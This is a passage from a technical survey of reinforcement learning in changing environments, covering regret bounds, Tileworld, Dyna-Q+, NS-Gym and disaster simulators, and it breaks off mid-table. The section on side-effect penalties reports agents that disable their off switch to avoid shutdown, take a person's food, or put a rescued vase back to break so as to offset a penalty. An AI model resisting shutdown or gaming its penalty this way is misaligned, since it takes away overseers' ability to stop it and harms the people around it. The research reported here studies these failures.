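A fixed window discards useful data when nothing has changed, so it would be better to restart only at a real change. If a run of T steps has L stationary stretches and the agent restarts exactly between them, its regret is about √(T/L) per stretch and √(LT) in total. With one change in a million steps, the total is about 1,400. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that earlier methods with a fixed window, discount or restart interval guarantee only L^(1/3)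 · T^(2/3), which is about 12,600 here.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) combines an ordinary learner with a statistical test that triggers restarts. A successor, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), can use any stationary bandit algorithm as the learner. Its guarantee requires enough time between changes for the test to collect the samples it needs.

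Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, needs no advance knowledge of how often or how much the environment changes. Its stated bound is of the order of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T. MASTER starts from a learner that makes optimistic predictions of the reward it could earn. It schedules many copies of this learner at random, for short and long periods, and the active copy with the shortest period always chooses the action. Each new copy starts fresh, so it may try an option that a longer-running copy has stopped choosing. MASTER restarts from scratch if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic prediction so far, which means something has improved, or if rewards fall well short of the predictions, which means something has got worse.

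Gerogiannis and colleagues found that these tests are too conservative to be useful. Neither can trigger in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, and for a simple two-armed bandit the minimum is 143 billion. Below these minimums, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds the total reward available in runs of up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for runs of that length.

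They later reported an error in the proof. At the start of a block, MASTER randomly decides when each copy will run. The proof assumes that the block hasn't yet ended in a restart, but still uses the original probabilities for that random choice. This is wrong because the copies that run affect when a restart happens, so the probabilities change once we know that the block hasn't ended. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, doubt that the error is easy to fix. If they are right, MASTER's bound for MDPs currently lacks a valid proof. The bandit case is better supported, since Wei and Luo credit earlier, more specialised algorithms with achieving near-optimal regret without prior knowledge.

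The critics' own alternative, DARLING, occasionally interrupts the learner for a *probing episode* of random actions. It records the rewards and next states separately for each combination of state, action and step, tests each record for a shift in its average, and restarts the learner if it finds one. Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved that, with N abrupt changes over T episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(S·A·H³·N·T). DARLING matches this bound up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough.

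They tested it on ten small benchmark problems over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. It collected more reward than every other method compared in every test with abrupt changes, although almost all the experiments violated the conditions the proof requires.

| Method | Order of regret | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts for bandits (Besbes and colleagues) | (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | The budget |
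| Sliding window for MDPs (Cheung and colleagues) | D · (Bᵣ + Bₚ)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4) | The budgets, or a second algorithm that tunes the window |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T; proof disputed | No prior knowledge of the changes |
| DARLING for MDPs (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | √(S·A·H³·N·T) | Changes far apart, every state within reach |

### Improvements that nobody notices

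Now suppose that corridor A stays at 90% and corridor B improves from 50% to 100%. Neither robot notices, because neither ever goes to B, and a shorter window doesn't change that. Each robot loses, on average, 100 successes per 1,000 tries for as long as it runs.

*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) distinguishes changes that show up in normal operation, like the boxes in corridor A, from those the agent can find only through scheduled exploration. Dyna-Q+, an older learning algorithm, encourages such exploration with a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried in a long time.

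A robot could take corridor B on one try in 50. While B is still at 50%, those 20 tries per 1,000 lose 0.4 successes each, or 8 in all. The robot could switch to B after succeeding there five times in a row, which would happen only one time in 32 if B were still at 50%. After B improves, switching takes about 250 tries and the robot loses about 25 successes in that time, but none after that. A static test still favours a robot that never checks B, which scores 900 out of 1,000 against about 892, even though it would do worse if the environment changed.

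Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Take a bandit with n options besides the current best, one of which may improve once without notice. The agent knows that the gap in reward is g, but not which option will improve, or when. If it may lose at most r when nothing changes, its lowest worst-case loss when something does change is of the order of

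g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn),

and never more than gT. As long as the second term dominates and r is large compared with gn, halving the amount spent on checking roughly doubles the loss after a hidden improvement. Zhang's result holds even if rewards contain no randomness at all, so the difficulty comes entirely from not looking.

### Planning for the worst plausible drift

The remedies so far react after the rules change. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) describes an agent that plans for change in advance. The agent knows the present rules and a limit on how fast they can drift, but not the direction. It searches a tree of possible futures, as a chess program does, picking the action with the highest value on its own turns and assuming the most harmful drift on the environment's turns.

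Suppose a robot has to commit to one corridor for ten trips. Corridor A succeeds 90% of the time now but could get worse by up to 10 percentage points per trip, while corridor B stays at 50%. In the worst case, A yields 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0 = 4.5 expected successes and B yields 5, so a cautious robot chooses B. Over five trips, A yields at least 3.5 and B only 2.5, so the same robot chooses A. If A never gets worse, choosing B for ten trips gives up 4 expected successes, since A would have yielded 9.

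A full search quickly becomes too large as the robot looks further ahead. *Act as You Learn* (2024) adapts the idea to Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures.

### Separating what the agent controls

Exogenous changes that follow fixed rules use none of the variation budget, but they can still make learning harder. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write the split between exogenous state x and endogenous state e as

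P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | x, e, a)

R(x, e, a) = Rₓ(x) + Rₑ(x, e, a)

Since the best policy doesn't depend on Rₓ, the agent can subtract that reward and learn from Rₑ alone. This helps because the variance of the total reward is

Var(total) = Var(exogenous) + Var(endogenous) + 2·Cov(exogenous, endogenous).

Suppose a delivery robot's own results have a variance of 1, and the weather independently adds a variance of 9. Judging a policy by the total reward then takes about ten times as many episodes as judging it by the robot's own results, for the same precision. Subtracting the weather's effect can backfire if the two parts tend to offset each other (negative covariance), because the total may then vary less than the robot's part alone. Dietterich and colleagues derive a condition for when subtraction helps, and two algorithms for finding exogenous variables such as the weather.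 In their tests, removing those variables could speed up learning significantly.

When x affects e, as the person in the kitchen does, the agent still has to take x into account. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) studies a stricter model, in which the exogenous part affects neither the reward nor the part of the state that the agent can influence. In that model, once the agent has worked out which variables are exogenous, it can ignore them completely.

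### Change that follows the clock

Most of these results count time in steps or episodes, so the environment pauses while the agent updates its policy. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the environment changes with wall-clock time instead. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a box that keeps moving. It has ten seconds to prepare, and each policy update takes one second. If it runs ten episodes with one update after each, it gets plenty of data on where the box is going, but its policy is poorly trained. If it runs four episodes with three updates after each, its policy is better trained, but it predicts the box's position less accurately.

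When the environment changes only once per episode, an agent can train longer between episodes without the environment changing further. When the environment changes with wall-clock time, the agent has to choose how long to train, so Lee and colleagues define a variation budget that depends on that choice. A longer interval lets more change build up before the agent next observes the environment. Their method forecasts the next state of the environment, trains on the forecast, and picks an interval that balances forecasting errors against errors from too little training. It earned more reward than four standard methods on three simulated movement tasks. It assumes that the agent gets a noisy reading of whatever is changing after every episode, so the changes aren't silent. A language-model agent that reasons at length before acting faces a similar trade-off.

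### Where the guarantees stop

Most of the bounds apply to small problems in which the agent can keep a separate record for every state. Even for these problems, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. For an MDP with ten states, four actions, a diameter of 5 and a total budget of 1, the formula of Cheung and colleagues gives a maximum loss of about 1.5 million over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent can earn at most 1 per step, so it cannot lose more than 1 million. Larger problems have too many states to record separately. A kitchen with 20 objects that can each be in ten places has 10²⁰. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* avoids counting states by assuming that the rules are smooth functions of continuous quantities such as position and speed, and measures the budget as the distance between successive functions.

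Regret also doesn't measure computing time. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) proves that after a change to a single state and action, updating the values of all states can take almost as many operations as there are states. The proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. This is also a worst case, and many real changes affect only a few nearby states. An agent may not need exact values for the rest.

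The most important assumption for robots is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cheung and colleagues require that it can always get from any state to any other, and DARLING's guarantee requires that random actions keep reaching every state. In the corridor example, the robot misses one delivery when a trip fails, and it can try again. If corridor A had changed because the floor collapsed, the first failure would have ended the run, and a shorter memory would not have prevented that.

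## Experiments in small simulated worlds that change at a set rate

Regret bounds cover the worst sequence of changes an agent could face. To measure how much worse an agent performs under more ordinary change, researchers build small simulated worlds, set how fast they change, and run the same agent at each speed.

### Tileworld

An early example is Tileworld, a grid where a simulated robot scores points by moving tiles into holes. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, made it dynamic and unpredictable. Objects appear and disappear during a run, regardless of what the robot does. The researcher sets how often this happens and can also adjust the robot, including how readily it stops to reconsider its plan. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way to manage reconsideration depends largely on the environment.

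In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this idea using a simplified Tileworld. They varied the time it takes to make a plan and the rate of world change, which is how fast the world's clock runs compared with the agent's. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. They measured success by *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved in that run.

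Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents spent too much time planning. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they dropped plans for holes that had vanished and went for new ones nearby.

Planning time affects whether a bold or a cautious agent does better. Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one tick of the clock, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 ticks. A cautious agent plans before every move, so it needs 10 × (2 + 1) = 30. If the hole has a 1% chance of vanishing at each tick, the bold agent finds it still there 89% of the time and the cautious agent 74%. If planning takes no time, both agents need ten ticks. Then if the hole vanishes after three moves, the cautious agent heads for another one immediately,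 while the bold agent makes seven more moves to reach an empty square.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The original had given the agent very little to think about, so Pollack added choices. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burned more fuel. A committed agent ignored new options that conflicted with its current plan, unless one was important enough to trigger an override.

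Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one by a modest margin, and the difference was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. The benefit of commitment grew and then shrank as the world changed faster.

Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few new options and plenty of time to consider them. As the pace rises, the agent has more options to consider and less time to act on them, so it does better by ignoring most of them. In a very fast world the agent can complete only a few tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more. At the fastest setting, both agents scored very poorly.

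In Pollack's experiment, committed agents never did worse than agents that constantly reconsidered their plans, even in fast-changing worlds. This may be partly because the override let a committed agent change its plan for something important, which a purely bold agent could not do.

This experiment also shows why one rate of change is not enough, since a researcher who tested only the slowest or the fastest setting would have concluded that commitment made no difference. Pollack accepts that Tileworld is highly artificial, but defends this as a way to get enough control for systematic experiments. Pollack expects similar competing effects in other settings, but researchers would have to measure where the peak falls in each one.

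### Thinking while the world moves on

Language-model agents face the same trade-off, because long reasoning takes time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this with three games that continue while the agent reasons. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road while cars keep moving. In Snake, apples appear and soon vanish. In Overcooked, the agent cooks with a partner who acts independently. Each game advances one step whenever the model has generated a set number of tokens (pieces of words), so the results don't depend on the computer's speed. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing straight ahead.

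Wen and colleagues compared three designs, using the DeepSeek models V3 and R1:

- A *planning agent* reasoned for as long as it needed. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 when each game step allowed 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when a step allowed only 4,000. In one game of Snake it followed an outdated plan into a wall, because the snake had moved while it was thinking.
- A *reactive agent* always answered in time, so faster games didn't hurt it. But its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complex.
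- *AgileThinker* ran two models at once. One planned at length, while the other chose each move from the latest state of the game and whatever the planner had written so far. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure increased.

The planning agent scored slightly higher than AgileThinker when agents had the most time per step, which is closest to a static test, but far lower when they had the least. Faster models would shift the point at which the ranking reverses, but an agent can still lose by thinking for too long. Cutting the reasoning short didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at the token limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent using V3.

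*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) suggests that AgileThinker's design is not enough by itself. Two methods that trained models under time limits averaged 83% and 61% reward on unfamiliar tasks. AgileThinker, whose model had trained in environments that wait for the agent to act, averaged 18%.

### A path that closes and a path that opens

Agents in Tileworld can see new holes appear, but other changes go unnoticed unless the agent looks for them. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* compares two such changes in small mazes.

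Sutton's agents, called Dyna, learn a model of the maze as they explore it. After every real step, they practise on ten imaginary steps generated from the model. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a value Q(x, a) for taking action a in position x. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α · [r + ε√n + γ · e(y) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward, y is the next position, and e(y) is the value of the best action there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each update moves the old value. The bonus is ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried action a in position x, and ε sets how strongly the bonus encourages exploration.

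For example, with ε = 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 2,500. The bonus also applies to imaginary steps, so its effect spreads backwards through the model. The agent can therefore plan a route to a distant part of the maze to test one action there.

In the blocking test, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Sutton averaged the results over 50 runs. Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ reliably found the new path about 800 steps after it opened. An older version, Dyna-AHC, received almost no reward after the change.

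In the shortcut test, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path. Then a shorter path also opened. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

The shortcut is harder to notice than a closed path because, as with the improved corridor, the old route still works as the agent's model predicts. The agent can correct its model when a path closes, because it walks into a barrier where the model predicts open floor. After a shortcut opens, the model still has a wall where the gap now is, so more planning with it keeps selecting the long route.

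Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened, because it kept testing actions that turned out to be useless. Sutton concluded that it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q in a static environment but far better in a changing one. However, Dyna-Q+ learned the original route fastest. A short static test could therefore favour Dyna-Q+ and a long one could favour Dyna-Q, but neither would measure how well the agents handle change.

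Sutton acknowledges that the mazes are small enough for an agent to explore every position, and that the agent always knows exactly where it is. In a kitchen, an agent couldn't retest every action in every state, so it would need some idea of what is likely to have changed. Dayan and Sejnowski partly addressed this in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* by deriving the bonus from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty. They compared their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

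### Predicting a hidden change

If the environment changes in a regular way, an agent can learn the pattern and prepare for the next change, which can work better than searching for the change after it happens.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) studies environments with a hidden quantity, z, that changes between episodes. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target it can't see. After each episode, the target moves to another point on a circle. The arm's reward depends on how close it gets, so its past rewards contain information about where the target was.

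Their method, LILAC, works in three stages:

1. After each episode, one neural network estimates z from what happened.
2. A second network, which has a memory, uses the sequence of past estimates to predict the next z.
3. The policy acts on that prediction for the whole of the next episode.

The experiments compared LILAC with three other learning methods in four environments: the robot arm, a running robot with changing winds and target speeds, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an open area where the agent collects food. LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards in all four, though each method had only three runs per environment.

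One of the other methods, soft actor-critic, pooled its experience from every episode and learned an average behaviour. This fails when the target moves around a circle. If the target spends equal time at every point, an arm that always goes to the centre minimises its average distance from the target but never reaches it.

Xie and colleagues also varied the distance the target moved between episodes, from 0.2 to 0.8 radians (about 11 to 46 degrees). LILAC's performance hardly changed, even though the fastest setting has almost four times the variation budget of the slowest, because the target moved in a regular way that LILAC could predict. When the target stayed still, LILAC did as well as soft actor-critic, so its ability to handle change did not reduce its performance in that test. It did somewhat worse when the target moved, which Xie and colleagues attribute to imprecise predictions.

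The main limitation is that z never changes during an episode, so LILAC cannot revise its estimate if someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it. As a next step, Xie and colleagues suggest updating the estimate during the episode.

### Changing the rules during an episode

NS-Gym changes the environment during an episode. In their main experiments, Keplinger and colleagues tested six planning and learning methods in four small worlds. Each method trained or planned in a version of the world with fixed rules, then ran in one whose rules changed, either once after the first action or gradually over several steps.

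In Frozen Lake, the agent originally moved in its intended direction 70% of the time. After its first move, this probability changed to 40%, 60% or 80%. The table gives the proportion of runs in which the agent reached the goal when it was not told about the change.

| Method | How it chooses actions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATS | Plans for the most harmful future drift | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
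| ADA-MCTS | Explores cautiously and learns the new rules as it acts | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| DDQN | Follows a policy learned in advance | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| AlphaZero | Combines a learned policy with search | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| MCTS | Searches by sampling possible futures | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The two cautious methods, RATS and ADA-MCTS, did best on the slipperiest ice, but caution didn't help everywhere. In Bridge, the agent earns 1 for crossing and loses 1 for falling into a hole. When the probability of moving as intended dropped to 40% without notice, RATS averaged −0.98, which means it almost always fell. AlphaZero averaged −0.26, and it did best when the probability was 60% or 80%.

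These scores don't directly measure the harm done by a change, because the change also makes the task easier or harder. A change from 70% to 80%, for example, makes the ice less slippery, so an agent may do well without adapting. Ideally, researchers would compare each agent with one that follows the best policy for the new rules, as dynamic regret does, but Keplinger and colleagues note that this policy is usually unknown.

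The tests with notification are a partial substitute, because they give the planner an up-to-date model. On the slipperiest ice, RATS scored 0.61 with the new model and 0.60 without it. Not knowing the new rules barely lowered its score, so its failures there must have had other causes, such as the difficulty of the task or the limits of its planning. In Bridge, the new model raised its score from −0.98 to 0.34, so much of that failure came from planning with the old rules.

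Notification could help a lot. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. In this experiment, the pole gained mass at every step. A method that combined search with an older policy lasted 109 steps on average without notification and 1,392 with it.

But notification sometimes made performance worse. When the ice became less slippery, DDQN reached the goal in 91% of runs without notice and only 53% with it. The notified version had 0.4 seconds to gather data and retrain, and this hurried training may have damaged a policy that already worked well and didn't need to be replaced.

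Keplinger and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison that included an unchanged world. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DDPG, to keep a pendulum upright, then made the pendulum heavier without giving the algorithms any information about the change. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Pendulum's mass | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | −153 | −148 |
| 1.5 | −236 | −197 |
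| 2.0 | −321 | −677 |

DDPG and PPO scored almost the same in the unchanged world, and DDPG did better after a moderate change. After the larger change, DDPG's score was more than twice as bad as PPO's, which the first two tests would not have revealed.

### When the agent triggers the change

In NS-Gym, the experimenter sets the schedule of changes, whereas in *AbideGym* the changes depend on what the agent does. *AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) adapts a grid game where the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. If the agent goes too long without moving, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears, which the agent must step on to unlock the door. If it stays still even longer, the grid grows, for example from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6, and the agent returns to the start.

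These changes aren't fully exogenous, because the agent's own inactivity triggers them. In Khetarpal and colleagues' terms, they are active rather than passive. Aryan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it makes the changes reproducible and puts pressure on agents that are stuck. However, agents also face different tests depending on how they behave. An agent that walks straight to the key and the door never encounters a change, so its success doesn't show whether it could adapt. An agent that paces back and forth without making progress may not trigger a change either, because the timer counts the steps since it last moved.

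AbideGym's state includes a flag for whether the change has happened. To test an agent on unannounced change, an experimenter would have to hide this flag from it. Aryan and colleagues present AbideGym as a tool for such experiments rather than as a comparison of agents.

The experimenter's choice of change helps decide which method looks best, even in a world with a fixed schedule. A curiosity bonus is well suited to a maze where a shortcut opens. LILAC is well suited to a target that moves around a circle, but it would have much less to predict if the target jumped at random. Experiments in small worlds can measure precisely how an agent responds to a particular change at a particular rate. Converting those results into an expected failure rate for a real kitchen or website would also require knowing how often that change happens there, which the experiments can't measure.

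### Agents that prevent other people's changes

An agent can also respond to exogenous change by stopping it, even when it should leave things alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found this problem while studying how to stop agents from doing unnecessary damage. For example, a robot that earns a reward only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the robot's effect on its environment:

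total reward = task reward − w · d(current state, baseline state)

The weight w sets how much side effects matter, and d measures how far the current state is from a *baseline*, the state the designer uses for comparison.

With the obvious baseline, the state at the start of the episode, the penalty covers everything that has changed since then, including changes that other people made. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

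An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. When the agent was penalized for changes relative to a baseline, and that baseline was the starting state, it learned to remove the dish so that the person couldn't eat the sushi. The penalty measured change by *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states compared with the baseline. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state where the dish is full. The penalty counts this loss, so the agent prevents it.

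Another baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But it causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their second test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

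Their solution is the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Saving the vase then incurs a single penalty, when the agent earns its reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to break it. Some actions, such as putting a vase on the belt, do harm only later. To account for these, the method also compares what would happen with and without the latest action if the agent did nothing afterward.

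The table shows results for one version of relative reachability, which counts states as less reachable if they take longer to reach. The third test, Box, is static. The agent has to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner.

| Baseline | Sushi (moving belt) | Vase (moving belt) | Box (static) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the person's food | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction since the start | Passes | Puts the vase back to break | Passes |
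| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three baselines pass the static test. If only the agent changes the world, the starting state and the state after doing nothing are identical, so no static test can distinguish those two baselines. A designer who tested only in Box would have had no reason to avoid the starting-state baseline, and could have built a robot that takes people's food away.

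Krakovna and colleagues ran each combination with 20 random seeds and used the penalty weight that worked best for that combination in each world, so the failures weren't just due to a badly chosen weight. Another version of relative reachability, which ignores travel time and penalises only losses, passed all three tests with the ordinary inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version never penalises it and the agent has no penalty to offset.

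The same combination failed a fourth test, in which a person may switch the agent off before it reaches its goal. The agent learned to disable the off switch. Agents that used the starting state as the baseline did not disable it, probably because doing so was irreversible. So a baseline that stops an agent from interfering with someone's meal may not stop it from interfering with its own shutdown.

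These methods are also hard to use outside small grids. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Even with such a model, doing nothing can be a poor standard of comparison in a changing world. In their example, an agent is driving along a winding road, and the car would crash if the agent did nothing. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

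## Tests in household and disaster simulators where objects move or burn

An agent in a small grid world knows exactly where everything is and never drops what it picks up. In a three-dimensional simulator, it has to recognise objects in camera images, navigate around furniture and keep hold of things, so it can fail for many reasons besides change. A *paired test* runs the same task with and without exogenous change to separate the effect of change from these other causes of failure. Most household and disaster benchmarks lack such a pair, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much change contributed to an agent's failures.

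### Rescuing objects from fire, flood and wind

An early example is HAZARD, the set of disaster tests that Zhou and colleagues built on ThreeDWorld and released in January 2024.

In the fire scenes, every object has a temperature, which the simulator updates at each frame:

new temperature = (1 − d) · old temperature + d · surrounding temperature

The surrounding temperature is an average of the temperatures of the room and nearby objects, with closer objects counting for more. The parameter d sets how quickly heat transfers. An object catches fire at its ignition point, burns for a set time and then stays burnt. Fire also spreads across the floor from square to square, and the longer a square burns, the more likely it is to ignite its neighbours.

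In the flood scenes, water spreads through a room and rises. Light objects float away, and the water damages anything that isn't waterproof. The wind scenes are outdoors, where a steady force and random turbulence blow objects around.

The agent has to find valuable objects and put them somewhere safe, such as a bag or a shopping cart. It can walk to an object, pick it up, drop it or look around. Each disaster has 100 scenes, 25 in each of four rooms or outdoor areas. One room and one outdoor area are for testing only, so for each disaster, agents can train on 75 scenes and be tested on 25 new ones.

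HAZARD has three measures. *Value* is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves, and a damaged object counts for half its value. *Step* is the average number of steps per rescued object. *Damage* is the share of rescued objects that the fire or flood had already damaged. The table shows value, in percent, for agents that received a correct label for every object in view.

| Agent | How it chooses | Fire | Flood | Wind |
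|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Goes for the nearest object | 35.4 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| Random | Picks among useful actions at random | 43.8 | 28.1 | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Follows a trained policy | 46.1 | 35.0 | 12.4 |
| Tree search | Simulates possible plans | 75.9 | 43.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | Reads a description of the scene and its recent history | 77.8 | 45.7 | 31.1 |

The reinforcement learning score is weak evidence of how well that method works in general. Zhou and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps instead of the usual million, partly because the physics simulation ran slowly. Agents that trained for longer also ended up only looking around, so the table shows a version from before that happened.

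Tree search and GPT-4 both had information about how the scene was changing. Tree search projected each object's condition forward at its recent rate of change, and GPT-4 received a list of past temperatures. In one fire, GPT-4 could go for an apple worth 1 point, 17 metres away and already at 71 °C, or for one of two bags worth 5 points each. It chose the farther bag, 34 metres away, because it was the coolest and might not catch fire before the agent arrived.

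The language-model agent did worse when objects moved. In one wind scene, it could see a basket worth 1 point, 25 metres away, and a backpack worth 5 points, 14 metres away. It set off for the backpack, but the wind carried the backpack away and the agent couldn't catch up. The closer, more valuable object would have been the right choice without wind, but in wind the agent also has to compare its own speed with the object's. If the agent walks at 1 metre per second and the backpack drifts directly away at half that speed, reaching it takes 28 seconds instead of 14. If the backpack moves away as fast as the agent walks, the agent never reaches it.

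Other failures were unrelated to environmental change. In one simulated fire, the model reasoned that none of the hairbrushes in view was worth saving and that it should look for other objects, but then chose to fetch a hairbrush.

Zhou and colleagues report no scores for the same rescues without a disaster, so we can't tell how much of the lost value is due to environmental change. Comparing the disasters with each other doesn't tell us either. Scores are much lower in wind than in fire, but the wind task is also outdoors, and the agent has to carry objects to fixed shopping carts instead of putting them in a bag it is holding, which it might do badly even without wind.

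The damage measure gives a partial answer. In the fire scenes, 15.9% of the objects that GPT-4 rescued were damaged. If all objects were worth the same, its score of 77.8 means that it rescued about 85% of them, losing about 7 points to damage and 15 to objects it left behind. In the flood scenes, 64.9% of its rescued objects were damaged, and on the same assumption it lost about 22 points to damage and 32 to objects left behind. The disaster certainly caused the damage, but the objects left behind may have floated out of reach, or the agent may have run out of time.

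HAZARD tests perception by comparing agents that receive object labels with agents that must identify objects using a vision model. Without the labels, GPT-4's score in fire fell from 77.8 to 67.7, and the tree search's fell from 75.9 to 59.2. A similar comparison with the fire switched off would have measured how much the fire lowered scores. Zhou and colleagues also built a planner that knows everything that will happen in a scene and picks the best rescue plan. They used it to produce training examples but did not report its score, which would have shown how much any agent could save at best.

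### Newer fire tests

Jang, Rho and colleagues (2026) report more recent HAZARD scores in *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments*. They ran five methods on the fire and flood scenes, all using Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes images and text. Value ranged from 38.5 to 43.7 in fire and from 49.0 to 49.8 in flood.

These scores are lower than GPT-4's in fire and higher in flood, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The newer study reports about 1,100 to 1,500 steps, compared with about 150 for GPT-4, so the studies probably counted steps differently. The flood scenes also no longer separate the methods by value, since three of the five scored exactly 49.83 with no variation across three random seeds. Results from a 4-billion-parameter model are also a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

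HAZARD's agents can't fight the fire, and by default the fire can't hurt them. Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FireGround*, changed the first of these limits. In their simulated homes, robots can put out fires and lead people to safety. Each burning object has an intensity that follows the rule

new intensity = old intensity + (growth rate − suppression rate × number of robots) × time

and an object ignites its neighbours once its intensity passes a threshold.

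In real-time runs, the fire also keeps growing while the model decides what to do, so a slow or weak agent faces a harder test. Suppose a sofa fire has an intensity of 30 and grows by 2 per second, and one robot reduces it by 5 per second. A robot that starts immediately puts it out in 10 seconds. If the model thinks for 20 seconds first, the intensity reaches 70 and the robot needs about 23 seconds. If the threshold for spreading is 50, the curtains are also burning by then.

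Zu and colleagues found that models did worse in several settings when given camera images instead of written records of what was in view. Exploring more of the home didn't reliably improve results. In their basic task, one robot knows where all the fires are. Each of three variants makes one change, either adding people to rescue, restricting the robot's view or adding more robots. Comparing these variants with the basic task can show how much each change matters, but not how much the spread of the fire matters, because the fire spreads in every version.

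### Objects that someone has moved

A more ordinary household problem is that someone has moved an object, such as a cup. *HitMem* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, Dyna-THOR, which uses AI2-THOR and has 12 scenes with five tasks each.

The robot first explores the scene and builds a memory of where things are. A second agent then moves objects that the robot will need, without telling it. In one task, the robot has 500 steps to put a remote control in a box and then put the box on an armchair, but the other agent has moved the box from beside the television to a sofa. Because the objects move before the robot starts the task, this tests whether it can recover from an outdated memory, rather than whether it can react to something moving in front of it.

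Tang and colleagues compared five memory systems, all with GPT-4o as the planner.

| System | How it handles change | Tasks completed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA | Keeps its original memory | 2 of 60 | 3.3% |
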